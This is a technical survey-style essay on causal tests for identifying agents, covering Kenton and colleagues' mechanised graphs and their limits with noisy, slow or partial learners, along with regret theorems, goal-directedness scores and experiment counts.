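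In the job market, the proportion of hard workers is relevant to the firm's hiring rule because the firm can't observe temperament directly. The workers' rule for going to university is also relevant, since it determines what a degree reveals about temperament. The hiring rule is relevant to the worker, but the proportion of hard workers isn't, because each worker already knows their own temperament.

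That last answer depends on what we count as rational. Hammond and colleagues show that the proportion of lazy workers matters if a worker's rule only has to be best on average. If no workers are lazy, any instruction for lazy workers is as good as any other, so more rules count as best than when some workers are lazy. The optimal-play assumption removes this dependence because it requires a rule to be best even in situations that never come up.

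Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their five assumptions, Algorithm 1 draws an arrow into a decision rule exactly when the graph marks the variable as relevant. Algorithm 3 can therefore give every variable a mechanism and draw the arrows without experiments. It marks an arrow as terminal if it comes from one of the agent's utilities and there is a path from the decision to that utility that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

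For the job market, it draws five arrows between mechanisms. Three go from the proportion of hard workers, the workers' rule and the firm's payoffs to the hiring rule. Two go from the hiring rule and the workers' payoffs to the workers' rule. Only the two arrows from payoffs are terminal. A modeller who has drawn a game graph can list in advance which changes should produce a response, then check whether they do.

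By Theorem 2, applying Algorithm 3 to a game graph that meets the assumptions, and then Algorithm 2 to the resulting mechanised graph, always returns the original game graph.

Starting from a mechanised graph is harder. Theorem 3 covers graphs that Algorithm 1 could have produced from a game meeting the assumptions. Translating such a graph into a game graph and back returns the original if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal arrow. Since only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, this condition allows only decision rules to respond to other mechanisms.

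The recommendation system with a fitted user model fails this condition because its mechanism for predicted clicks responds to another mechanism, even though predicted clicks are not a decision. Algorithm 3 draws arrows only into decision rules, so it can't restore the arrow that Algorithm 2 discarded. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentive analysis based on game graphs only when the mechanisms of non-decisions have no incoming arrows, which corresponds to the extra condition in Theorem 3.

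### Where mechanisms are independent

Many methods in causal machine learning rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which is that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. Researchers have used the principle to work out which of two variables causes the other and to learn from partly labelled data. Kenton and colleagues note that it also played a role in the discovery of the first exoplanet known to have water in its atmosphere.

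Agents violate both parts. The first fails because moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule. The second fails because the mouse's rule carries information about its surroundings. For example, if we learn that an optimal mouse has settled on going left, we can infer that either the ice usually makes it slip or the cheese is usually on the left, but not both.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any mechanism that is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one. Methods that depend on it are therefore safe only for data from processes that contain no agents. Sociological data probably don't qualify, and neither do data from reinforcement-learning programs during training. Kenton and colleagues hope that researchers can use Algorithm 1 to find the arrows that violate the principle and so learn where it applies.

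Hammond and colleagues reach the same view from game theory. In their mechanised games, all the arrows between mechanisms disappear only in the extreme case where agents choose their rules without considering anything else in the game.

Theorem 1 needs only part of the principle. The mechanism for predicted clicks can respond to users' opinions without violating the theorem's assumptions, as long as it doesn't do so for the sake of something that predicted clicks affect. Theorem 3 needs the principle to hold for everything except decisions.

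Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the detailed mechanisms that make up a variable don't respond to anything, the variable can't become a non-trivial agent when the system is described in less detail. This holds only if every change to a mechanism in the less detailed description corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and the less detailed description doesn't merge different values of the variable's direct causes.

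The ban on merging values matters because merging can make independent mechanisms look dependent. Suppose a survey records each pond only as low or high. If a larger share of the high ponds come from mountaintops, high ponds will be colder on average, even though the law relating altitude to temperature hasn't changed. In the survey data, the mechanism for temperature then appears to respond to a change in the mechanism for altitude, although no agent has made a choice.

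## What happens when a system adapts only partly or badly?

Theorem 1 covers agents that learn of every change and respond to it perfectly. Mice, firms and trained programs learn slowly, overlook some changes, and make mistakes. With systems like these, the adaptation test can miss real agents and find agents where there are none.

### Agents that don't seem to react

Even an optimal agent can look like a system that doesn't adapt if the experimenter's changes don't reverse its best choice. An optimal mouse goes to the same side when q drops from 0.9 to 0.6, but switches sides when q drops from 0.51 to 0.49. An experimenter who doesn't yet know what the system wants can't work out where its best choice reverses. They can try every value in a simulation, but someone studying a real firm may be able to make only small changes.

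Slow learners cause a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues measure a system's response after its learning has settled, but an outsider may not know when that is. Suppose that after the cheese moves, the mouse's chance of going right shrinks by 1% of its current value with each run. After 10 runs it still goes right 90% of the time, after 70 runs about half the time, and after 300 runs 5% of the time. An experimenter who stopped after 10 runs would probably conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

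The test can also miss an agent that learns about some changes but not others. A mouse might always know which side the cheese is usually on, but never learn anything about the ice. When the cheese moves, the mouse switches sides, so Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's rule. For the purpose check, the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands. A mouse that knew this would stop adapting, but this one still switches sides when the cheese moves. The arrow therefore fails the check, and Algorithm 2 labels the mouse's choice a chance variable, even though the mouse wants the cheese and adapts to where it is.

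A mouse with the opposite limitation learns about the ice but never learns that the cheese has moved. It keeps trying to reach the right-hand square, going left if the ice usually makes it slip. Because it behaves exactly like the mouse that likes the right-hand square for its warmth, the test correctly identifies its decision but wrongly labels the mouse's position a utility, when its goal is the cheese.

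### A noisy mouse

Suppose that a mouse learns about every change but often makes mistakes. It picks each direction with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that direction's success rate. Economists use rules of this kind to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. In the original set-up, the mouse goes right with probability

e^0.7 / (e^0.7 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.60.

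After the cheese moves and q falls to 0.1, the probability drops to 0.40.

This mouse doesn't play optimally, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it, but the two algorithms would still label it correctly given unlimited runs. Its rule depends only on the difference between the two success rates, (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Cutting either link makes the difference zero, and the mouse then goes each way half the time, whatever else changes.

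Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many runs. Each run reveals only one choice, so an experimenter with a limited number of runs has to estimate the mouse's rule by counting its choices. The table shows how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the mouse's response at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change | Goes right before | Goes right after | Runs needed before and after |
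|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves, q from 0.9 to 0.1 | 60% | 40% | about 100 each |
| Cheese moves, q from 0.9 to 0.6 | 60% | 52% | about 700 each |
| No slipping, cheese moves from always right to always left | 73% | 27% | about 15 each |

The noisy mouse reacts to the second change, which a perfect mouse would ignore, because it makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The third row shows the simplified game from the proof of Theorem 1, where the stakes are as high as they can be, which also makes imperfect agents easier to detect. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the mouse becomes less attentive. If the success rates mattered to the mouse only a tenth as much, moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 would shift its choices from 51% to 49%, and the experimenter would need about 10,000 runs in each condition.

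The purpose check is harder still, because the experimenter has to show that the mouse does *not* respond. No number of runs can prove that moving the cheese has exactly zero effect on how often the mouse goes right. Suppose the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its position and does 100 runs with the cheese on each side, and the mouse goes right exactly 50 times in both conditions. The true difference could still plausibly be as large as 14 percentage points, and the response detected earlier was only 20. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 runs in each condition.

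The check also fails if the mouse responds under even one way of making the cut. Suppose the experimenter makes 20 separate comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a response that isn't there. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the test would miss most noisy mice. A stricter standard of evidence would reduce false alarms but let through more systems that really do keep responding. The own-sake check has the opposite problem because a single response is enough to pass it, so after many comparisons, chance alone could make it look as though the mouse cared about the ice.

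### A marble in the deeper cup

The marble in the tilted dish passed both checks, and Kenton and colleagues rule out such cases only by assumption. Applying their definitions to a slightly different marble shows when the test would reveal the error.

An experimenter shakes a tray with two cups until a marble settles, which it always does in the deeper cup, then records which cup the marble is in and how high it is. If the cups are swapped, the marble settles on the other side. The marble stops responding once both cups are equally deep, so the arrow from the height mechanism to the cup mechanism passes both checks again. Since a marble's potential energy is proportional to its height, the test finds an agent that is minimising its energy.

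The result changes if the experimenter records the marble's height a minute after it settles. The experimenter can then make the cut another way, by moving the marble to a shelf as soon as it settles, whichever cup it is in. The cup no longer affects the recorded height, but the marble still rolls into the deeper cup, and still changes sides if the experimenter swaps the cups, because it responds only to the slope beneath it. The arrow therefore fails the purpose check, which is the correct result. A person whose pay depended on the marble's final height would stop caring about the cups once they learned about the shelf.

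The purpose check can therefore rule out a marble if the experimenter can intervene between the supposed choice and the supposed goal. But the mouse that knows nothing about ice fails for the same reason. Both keep responding when their response no longer makes any difference, so the check can't distinguish an agent with a gap in its knowledge from an object with no goals.

Noise makes the resemblance closer. If the marble is replaced with a microscopic bead, water molecules keep jostling it between the two hollows. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of finding the bead in a hollow is proportional to e^(−E), where E is the hollow's energy in units of thermal energy. If the two hollows differ by 0.4 units, the bead spends 60% of its time in the deeper one. If the experimenter swaps their depths, its share of time in the original hollow falls to 40%. The noisy mouse's figures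 are the same and come from the same formula, so relaxing the assumption of perfect play to include the mouse does not exclude the bead.

### Adapting in the wrong direction

Algorithm 1 checks whether a system's rule changes, but not whether the change helps. A mouse that went left when the cheese was usually on the right, and right when it was usually on the left, would get the cheese in 30% of runs on the original ice, fewer than the 50% it would get by choosing at random. It would still respond when the cheese moved and stop responding when its choice had no effect, so the algorithms would label its choice a decision and the cheese a utility, as they would for a perfect mouse.

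The mouse may dislike cheese and be good at avoiding it, or it may want the cheese but confuse left and right. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. Kenton and colleagues' assumption of optimal play removes this ambiguity, because a perfect player can't be bad at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, the utility label identifies what the system's choices depend on, but not whether the system wants more or less of it.

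Some systems behave worse after a change without adapting at all. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat still follows its old rule of calling for more output when the room is too cold, but this now makes the room colder, so the machine is on far more than before. An experimenter who recorded only how often the machine was on could mistake this for adaptation. They would also need to record what the thermostat does at each temperature to see that its rule hasn't changed.

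### Adaptation by degrees

With enough data, a mouse whose choices shift from 51% right to 49% gets the same labels as one whose choices shift from 100% to 0%. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that this yes-or-no answer fits poorly with Dennett's view that being an agent is a matter of degree.

MacDermott and colleagues, who invented the test, reply that adaptation comes in degrees. In their essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, they suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to what range of changes.

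- **Speed.** A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. An experiment lasting an hour would detect only the first. Researchers could allow for this by making interventions on different timescales.
- **Effectiveness.** Researchers could compare how well a system does with and without an intervention, using regret, which is how much expected utility a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. After the cheese moves, the noisy mouse would succeed 46% of the time if it kept its old rule, and it succeeds 54% of the time with its new one. A perfect mouse goes from 30% to 70%. The noisy mouse's adaptation therefore gains it 8 points out of a possible 40.
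- **Range.** A system may cope with many changes to its environment or only a few, and it may or may not be able to take on a new goal. The mouse that knows nothing about the ice adapts perfectly to one mechanism and not at all to the other.

A system can have more of one of these qualities than another system and less of a second. The Working Group's essay also counts coherence, or how consistently a system pursues the same goal across its decisions, and degrees of freedom, or how many options it has. The essay ranks AlphaGo above humans on coherence and far below them on degrees of freedom. An experimenter can therefore describe in what ways one system is more agent-like than another without being able to rank every system on a single scale.

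Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how well trained programs cope with change. They add up the value a program loses at each step by not taking the best available action, and compare this loss in training with the loss in the environment where the program is used. They prove an upper limit on the gap, and this limit grows with the difference between the environments and depends on the learning algorithm. In experiments with two small games, shifting the environment after training made the programs less rational, and varying it during training helped. The measure needs a known reward, so it can show how well an agent copes but not whether something is an agent.

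### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness. Following Dennett, it treats a system as having a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict what the system does.

Their mouse stands on an ordinary floor and can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. Randomness here means entropy, which gives the measure its name. When there is only one choice to make, these policies all have the form

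π_β(d) = exp(β · u(d)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′)),

where u(d) is the expected utility of option d and the sum runs over all the options. The number β sets how strongly the goal guides the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always makes the best choice. The noisy mouse's rule is the case β = 1, with success rates as utilities.

The score is the advantage that the best of these policies has over random guessing when predicting what the mouse actually does:

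score = max over β of E[log π_β(D) − log(1/k)],

where k is the number of options, the logarithms are natural, and the average is over the mouse's real behaviour.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the same probability, 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. For a perfect mouse, the best prediction is always certain and correct, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The noisy mouse, which goes right 60% of the time, scores only 0.02.

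One can read the score as the evidence each choice gives for the goal. Ten choices by the 80% mouse are typically about 7 times as likely under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing. Ten choices by the perfect mouse are 1,024 times as likely. The noisy mouse would need about 100 choices to reach a ratio of 7.

MacDermott and colleagues also computed the score for programs that move a player through a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes blows the player towards the drop. When they made a program choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score for an optimal program also fell, from 37.8 to 16.8, when they widened the target from one square to three, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

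An appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares the paper's measure with the adaptation test. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure has the advantage of giving a continuous score and being straightforward to compute, whereas they regard the adaptation test as theoretical. Their measure also doesn't require the system's utility to be among the recorded variables, because the analyst proposes a utility as a hypothesis and tests how well it predicts the behaviour. They say the main drawback is that a score may not carry over to conditions other than those in which the behaviour took place.

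On the original ice, a clockwork toy that always goes right scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. Moving the cheese and measuring again doesn't distinguish them. The toy now always avoids the cheese, but it still scores 0.69 because the measure gives equal credit for reliably achieving a goal and reliably failing at it. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. They also suggest that applying the measure to data from interventions might solve the problem, but they leave this to future work. In the mouse's world, one solution would be to require a single value of β to predict behaviour both before and after the cheese moves. No value would then predict the toy's behaviour better than chance, so the toy would score 0, while the perfect mouse would still score 0.69 and the noisy mouse 0.02.

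This combined score would grade adaptation without assuming perfect play, but it wouldn't exclude the bead. The bead's position follows the same formula as the noisy mouse's choices, so treating low energy as the bead's goal predicts its position exactly as well as treating cheese as the mouse's goal predicts its choices. Someone who agrees with Dennett that a goal is whatever makes a useful prediction may not see this as a problem.

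### What low regret guarantees

Another way to handle imperfect agents would be to count anything that meets a set standard of performance as an agent. Several theorems that connect performance under changing conditions to what an agent must have learned might seem to supply such a standard. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent whose regret stays low across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. When regret is small, the model's error is at most proportional to it, and an agent with no regret must have an exact model.

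Their proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes, and Levine illustrates the idea with a choice between two medical treatments. To add some numbers, suppose that treatment A cures 90% of patients with a certain hidden trait and 20% of everyone else, while treatment B cures 60% of all patients. The experimenter controls the share of patients with the trait and tells the doctor that share. Treatment A is better when the share exceeds 57%, so a perfect doctor switches there, and the switching point reveals something about the cure rates. If the doctor's cure rate may fall up to 5 percentage points below the best available, the switch could come anywhere between 50% and 64%. Halving the permitted regret would halve this range.

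If the trait raised treatment A's cure rate only from 57% to 63%, a doctor who always prescribed B would never lose more than 3 points, and so would meet the 5-point standard without ever responding to a change. Richens and Everitt accordingly find that weak causal links may be missing from the model they recover.

Their theorem covers only decisions that don't themselves affect the environment. That excludes the mouse, whose choice changes its position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed this restriction by studying agents that can follow instructions made up of many steps. If an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its choices determine the probability P of any transition in the environment to within

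√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, with P = 0.75 and n = 101, an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent reveals P to within 0.09, and one that succeeds only a tenth as often reveals it to within 0.19. Even badly flawed agents must therefore have learned a good deal about their environment, provided they can pursue long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any useful information about these probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even perfectly.

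Two papers from 2026 extend these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) deals with agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices and requires regret to be low only on average, not for every task. For a choice between two options, Nayebi starts from the identity

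relative loss = (chance of the worse choice) × (gap between the success rates) / (better success rate).

For the noisy mouse this is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.70, or about 23%. The identity also shows when good performance requires a system to adapt. A mouse that never loses more than 5% can make the worse choice at most 9% of the time in this set-up, so it must go right at least 91% of the time when q = 0.9 and at most 9% of the time when q = 0.1.

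If the cheese moves only from q = 0.55 to q = 0.45, a toy that always goes right succeeds 52.5% of the time before the move and 47.5% after it. Compared with the best choice, it loses nothing before the move and 9.5% after it. Its average loss is 4.8%, so it meets a 5% standard for average performance without adapting. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

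An experimenter who already knows the game can use regret to detect adaptation. If the cheese moves from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1, any mouse that keeps the same rule must lose at least 20 percentage points in one of the two conditions. The noisy mouse loses only 16 in each, so it must have adapted. But calculating these losses requires knowing which variable is the mouse's choice and that the mouse wants the cheese. The theorems all assume these facts, which the adaptation test is supposed to discover.

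No single level of regret separates systems that adapt from systems that don't. The mouse that always heads away from the cheese has the highest possible regret, even though it changes direction whenever the cheese changes sides. The toy that always goes right never responds to anything, but it has no regret when q moves from 0.9 to 0.6.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the experimenter can look up the agent's exact policy under every intervention. But an experimenter watching a real mouse sees only one choice at a time. Levine lists as an open problem how many such observations one would need to recover an agent's causal model to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret.

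## Can mechanisms be defined and changed in a real system?

To run the adaptation test, an experimenter has to measure and change mechanisms. This is easy in the mouse's world, because the modeller defined the mechanisms as p, q and a decision rule. Real mice, firms and trained programs have no predefined list of mechanisms, so someone has to decide which of their features are rules and which are events.

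### Which features are rules?

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. He agreed that the definition works well on a graph that already separates mechanisms from object-level variables. But he said that to apply it to a physical system, we would first need to know what counts as a policy, and what inside the system represents its influence on the world.

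A spinal reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. We could call it a decision rule, or we could treat it as part of the body's physics, like the stiffness of a joint. Causes don't run backwards in time, so a mouse's rule can't respond to cheese it hasn't reached yet. It must respond to something earlier that stands in for the cheese, such as a memory, which raises the question about representation. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

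Causal modelling in general has the same gap. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, argues that existing frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose or which physical changes count as interventions. Scientists fill the gap with their own understanding of terms like "employment rate", but a robot learning about its surroundings can't.

Cohen's remedy is to separate acting from waiting. A robot arm arranges some dominoes, perhaps turning one or putting a barrier between two others, and chooses one to push. It then pushes that domino and leaves the rest alone until they stop falling. The mechanisms are the features of the arrangement at the moment of the push that determine how the dominoes fall. By this standard, the mouse's decision rule is a mechanism because it is already in the mouse's brain when a run begins, just as the slipperiness is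 already in the floor.

Cohen also observes that interventions on independent mechanisms give the same result in either order. This holds for salting the ice and moving the cheese, but not for training the mouse and moving the cheese. If we train the mouse before moving the cheese, the mouse goes right. If we train it afterwards, it goes left, because its rule depends on where the cheese was during training.

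People cannot change some mechanisms, such as the law that relates altitude to temperature. If people can observe a mechanism only through the variable it governs, and can never alter it, then no experiment could show that a modeller was wrong about what would happen if it changed. One could argue that such a mechanism is only a belief in the modeller's head. Since people form beliefs by watching events, the arrow should then run from the object-level variable to the mechanism, not the other way round.

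Kenton and colleagues partly accept this. They advise modellers to include a variable only if it is fully clear how to measure and intervene on it, and they apply the same rule to mechanisms. Cohen is more permissive and notes that people can sensibly ask what would happen to the tides without the moon, although it isn't clear which imaginary actions a model should allow. We can answer the question about the moon because we have a well-tested theory of gravity. To answer a similar question about a firm, we would need a theory that reliably predicts how the firm would respond to an impossible change, and that theory would already give us the answer that the adaptation test is supposed to find.

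### Repetition as a dividing line

Tom Everitt, replying to Carey, agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables. He said that he and his co-authors should have drawn more attention to an appendix of their paper, which shows how a natural division arises when the same situation happens repeatedly.

The appendix works through the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options for a reward. To add some numbers, suppose there are two levers, and lever A gives a reward 80% of the time and lever B 20%. The program pulls a lever at random in the first round. After that, it pulls the same lever again after a win and switches after a loss.

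1. **Write out two rounds.** In the first round the program pulls lever X¹ and gets reward U¹. In the second it pulls X² and gets U². At the object level, the arrows are X¹ → U¹ and X² → U².
2. **Add the mechanisms.** Ũ¹ and Ũ² set how often each lever pays, and X̃¹ and X̃² are the program's rules for choosing. The second-round rule depends on what happened in the first round, so there are arrows from X¹ and U¹ to X̃².
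3. **Drop the first round's outcomes.** The payoffs influenced the second-round rule through the first reward, along the path Ũ¹ → U¹ → X̃². With U¹ gone, this path becomes a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃². The program pulls A in the second round if it pulled A and won, or pulled B and lost, which has probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.8. If we swap the payoffs of the two levers, the probability falls to 0.2.
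4. **Merge the two rounds.** X̃¹ and X̃² become a single variable X̃, and Ũ¹ and Ũ² become Ũ. Observing X̃ means observing the second-round rule, while intervening on Ũ means setting the payoffs in both rounds.

The result is a mechanised graph with X → U at the object level and an arrow from Ũ to X̃. This arrow passes the own-sake check because U affects nothing else. It also passes the purpose check because, if both levers give a reward equally often, the program is equally likely to pull either one in the second round, whatever that rate is. The test therefore labels the pull a decision and the reward a utility.

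The derivation answers Carey's question about representation, since the first round's outcomes are the earlier events that represent the payoffs. It also suggests treating variables that are new in each round as object-level and those that carry over between rounds as mechanisms.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, developed the idea into a general framework. The framework starts with a model of the whole learning process, in which events can change rules, and derives a second model that describes the system after learning. Ånestrand requires every learned rule in the second model to have stopped changing, arguing that someone who constantly changes their mind can't be described as pursuing one goal over time. If a rule changes only slightly between rounds, the second model can still be a useful approximation.

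Ånestrand suggests treating anything that never settles as an object-level variable governed by a constant mechanism. The lever program never settles, because it switches levers after every loss. Under this treatment, each pull depends on the previous pull and its reward, and the mechanism is the instruction to stay after a win and switch after a loss. Changing the payoffs doesn't change that instruction, so the test finds no agent. The same program does count as an agent if the modeller instead leaves the earlier rounds out of the graph and records how often it pulls each lever.

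Repetition therefore narrows the modeller's choice but doesn't remove it. Ånestrand says it isn't always clear which variables should be mechanisms, and gives the example of a system with two learners. A modeller who treats one learner's rule as an object-level variable may find that only the other learner settles down, and so count one agent instead of two.

### Decisions that happen once

Many decisions are made only once. Suppose two founders have to decide whether to sell their company. Nobody can change the terms and rerun the sale a few hundred times until their behaviour settles. An experimenter could offer different terms to many similar founders, but this would show how founders respond on average, not whether these two would have responded. The experimenter could also ask the two founders what they would have done, but would then be relying on their account of themselves.

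Another option is to treat the sale as one round of something larger, such as all the negotiations the founders have ever been in. The modeller then has to choose the larger series. Everitt took this approach to the reflex, arguing that evolution in other surroundings would have given people other reflexes. He therefore saw the reflex as "an agentic decision by evolution". The repetition took place among the person's ancestors, so the adapting system includes the process that produced the person.

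Even when a situation repeats, the formalism assumes that rules stay fixed within each round, and Algorithm 1 reports an error if they don't. But a chess player may change plans mid-game after an unexpected move. A modeller can avoid the error by including in the rule what the player will do if the opponent makes that move. A sufficiently detailed rule could cover every change of plan in advance.

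The more situations a rule covers, the less it needs to change, which makes adaptation harder to detect. Suppose the mouse can see where the cheese is before it sets off. On the original ice, its best rule is to go towards the cheese, whether the cheese is usually on the right or usually on the left. Moving the cheese for all the runs changes where the mouse goes but not its rule, so this experiment no longer reveals the adaptation. The experimenter has to change something else, such as the ice, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way and its best rule is to go away from the cheese. Trained networks that learn from what they read during a single run raise the same difficulty.

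### Responding to what it knows

An agent responds to what it has learned about a change, so the mouse needs repeated runs in the altered world. Kenton and colleagues note that when the agent is a person, the experimenter can simply explain the change.

Telling the agent about a change is often the only practical method. Ånestrand's example of adaptation is someone who brushes their teeth because they know that teeth decay otherwise. Most people who brush learned this from dentists and parents, not from going several years without brushing. If scientists discovered that brushing did no good, people would stop only once they heard about it and believed it.

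A failure to respond may therefore reflect ignorance, as with the firm that nobody told about its customers, and even plenty of experience may not cure it. Imagine a program in the mouse's place that keeps an average success rate for each direction and always chooses the higher one. Over its first 1,000 runs to the right it succeeded 700 times, and some early attempts told it that going left succeeds 30% of the time. The experimenter then moves the cheese, so that going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. After n more runs, the program's average for going right is

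(700 + 0.3n) / (1,000 + n) = 0.3 + 400 / (1,000 + n).

The average falls towards 0.3 but never reaches it, because the old successes keep it up, so the program always goes right. It encounters the change in every run, but it never goes left again and so never detects that the odds there have improved.

If the experimenter had moved the cheese before the first run, the same program would probably have learned to go left. This is why intervening on the payoffs in the bandit derivation means setting them in both rounds. The experimenter has to change the mechanism for the system's whole history, which for software means training a new copy from the beginning. With a firm or a person this is usually impossible, so the experimenter can only change the mechanism from now on and wait.

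A firm that receives a false report about its customers may change its price even though the customers haven't changed. Anyone who looked only at the price could mistakenly conclude that the firm had responded to a change in its customers. False reports can still be useful, because they show how a system would respond to a change in a mechanism that the experimenter can't alter.

### Two recommenders with the same game graph

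The recommendation system that chooses articles by predicted clicks shows why it matters how a system learns about mechanisms. Its game graph has five variables: the user's initial opinion, the system's model of that opinion, the recommended article, the user's opinion after reading it, and the predicted clicks. The predicted clicks depend on the article and the model of the initial opinion. The user's later opinion affects none of the other variables.

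This graph fits two different systems. Suppose the choice is between a calm article and an angry one. Users who read the calm article click on further articles 50% of the time. The angry article hardens the opinions of some readers, who then click 90% of the time, while its other readers click 30%. If a share h of its readers harden, the average click rate after the angry article is 0.3 + 0.6h.

In one design, engineers fit the prediction to records of past users. In the other, they set fixed scores by hand, which happen to be 60% for the angry article and 50% for the calm one. The table shows what each system learns to recommend if half of all readers harden and if only a fifth do.

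| Readers who harden | Design | Predicted clicks, angry article | Predicted clicks, calm article | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fitted to records | 60% | 50% | angry |
| 50% | fixed scores | 60% | 50% | angry |
| 20% | fitted to records | 42% | 50% | calm |
| 20% | fixed scores | 60% | 50% | angry |

When half of readers harden, the two designs make the same predictions and recommendations. They differ only when people's reactions change. In the fitted design, an arrow runs from the mechanism for users' later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. The design with fixed scores lacks this arrow. Both designs have an arrow from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommendation rule, because both systems would recommend something else if the predictions favoured it.

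Kenton and colleagues argue that the game graph hides this difference, but their argument depends on changing how strongly people react to angry articles, which no experimenter can do. An engineer would have to know that the fitted system learns about people only through its records, but could then easily edit those records to show that a fifth of readers harden, retrain the system and see whether it switches to the calm article. This test would distinguish the two designs.

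### How many experiments?

Even if an experimenter has settled on a list of variables, can change every mechanism, and can make sure that the system learns of each change, leave-one-out search would take 480 comparisons for the mouse. With n variables that take two values each, the experimenter has to set up 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other variables to find the arrows into one variable, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations in total. Each comparison uses two combinations that differ in a single variable, which gives n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons.

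| Object-level variables | Variables including mechanisms | Ordered pairs | Combinations to set up | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the mouse) | 6 | 30 | 192 | 480 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 5,120 | 23,040 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | about 10 million | about 100 million |

When a reader of the forum post asked about computation, Zachary Kenton, the lead author, estimated that the time needed would grow with the square of the number of variables, though he said he hadn't considered it in great detail. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, so the estimate would be right if each pair took a fixed number of experiments. But to be sure that an arrow is absent, the search may have to try every setting of the remaining variables. Kenton also suggested merging variables to make the graph smaller.

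Assuming two values per mechanism is optimistic, because Theorem 1 requires that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule. The mouse's position could copy its choice, do the opposite, always be left, or always be right, so it has four possible rules, as does the cheese. Counting these rules raises the mouse's total from 192 combinations to 640. A variable with five two-valued causes has 2³² possible rules, or more than four billion.

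Prior knowledge greatly reduces the number of training rounds needed. An experimenter who accepts that single events can't change the mouse's rule, and that neither the ice nor the cheese responds to anything, only needs to look for arrows into one mechanism. With two settings each for the ice and the cheese, this takes four rounds. For a system with ten object-level variables, one of them the suspected decision, it takes 2⁹ = 512. Checking whether the arrows are terminal takes further rounds, and an experimenter who suspects the wrong variable will miss the actual decision.

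*CORE* (2024) describes a program that learns by reinforcement to choose interventions efficiently as it reconstructs a causal graph. It worked on new graphs with up to 10 variables. A mechanised graph of that size has only five object-level variables, because each one needs a mechanism. *CORE* also wasn't designed for mechanisms that a system has to learn about, where each intervention may require a new round of training.

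### Looking for boundaries in data

A more practical approach is to answer the easier question of which parts of a program's surroundings its actions can affect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) introduces a method for finding these parts, called Interventional Boundary Discovery. It is meant for programs that learn from long lists of measurements, many of which have nothing to do with the task.

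The method replaces the program's actions with random ones and checks which measurements change.

- It records 80 runs of 200 steps in which a simple preset routine chooses the actions, and another 80 in which the actions are completely random.
- For each measurement, it calculates how much the value typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, because some effects take time to appear.
- It compares the two sets of runs with a standard statistical test, adjusted for the large number of comparisons, and keeps only the measurements that differ.

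The whole procedure takes 32,000 steps. A learning program then trains using only the measurements that remain.

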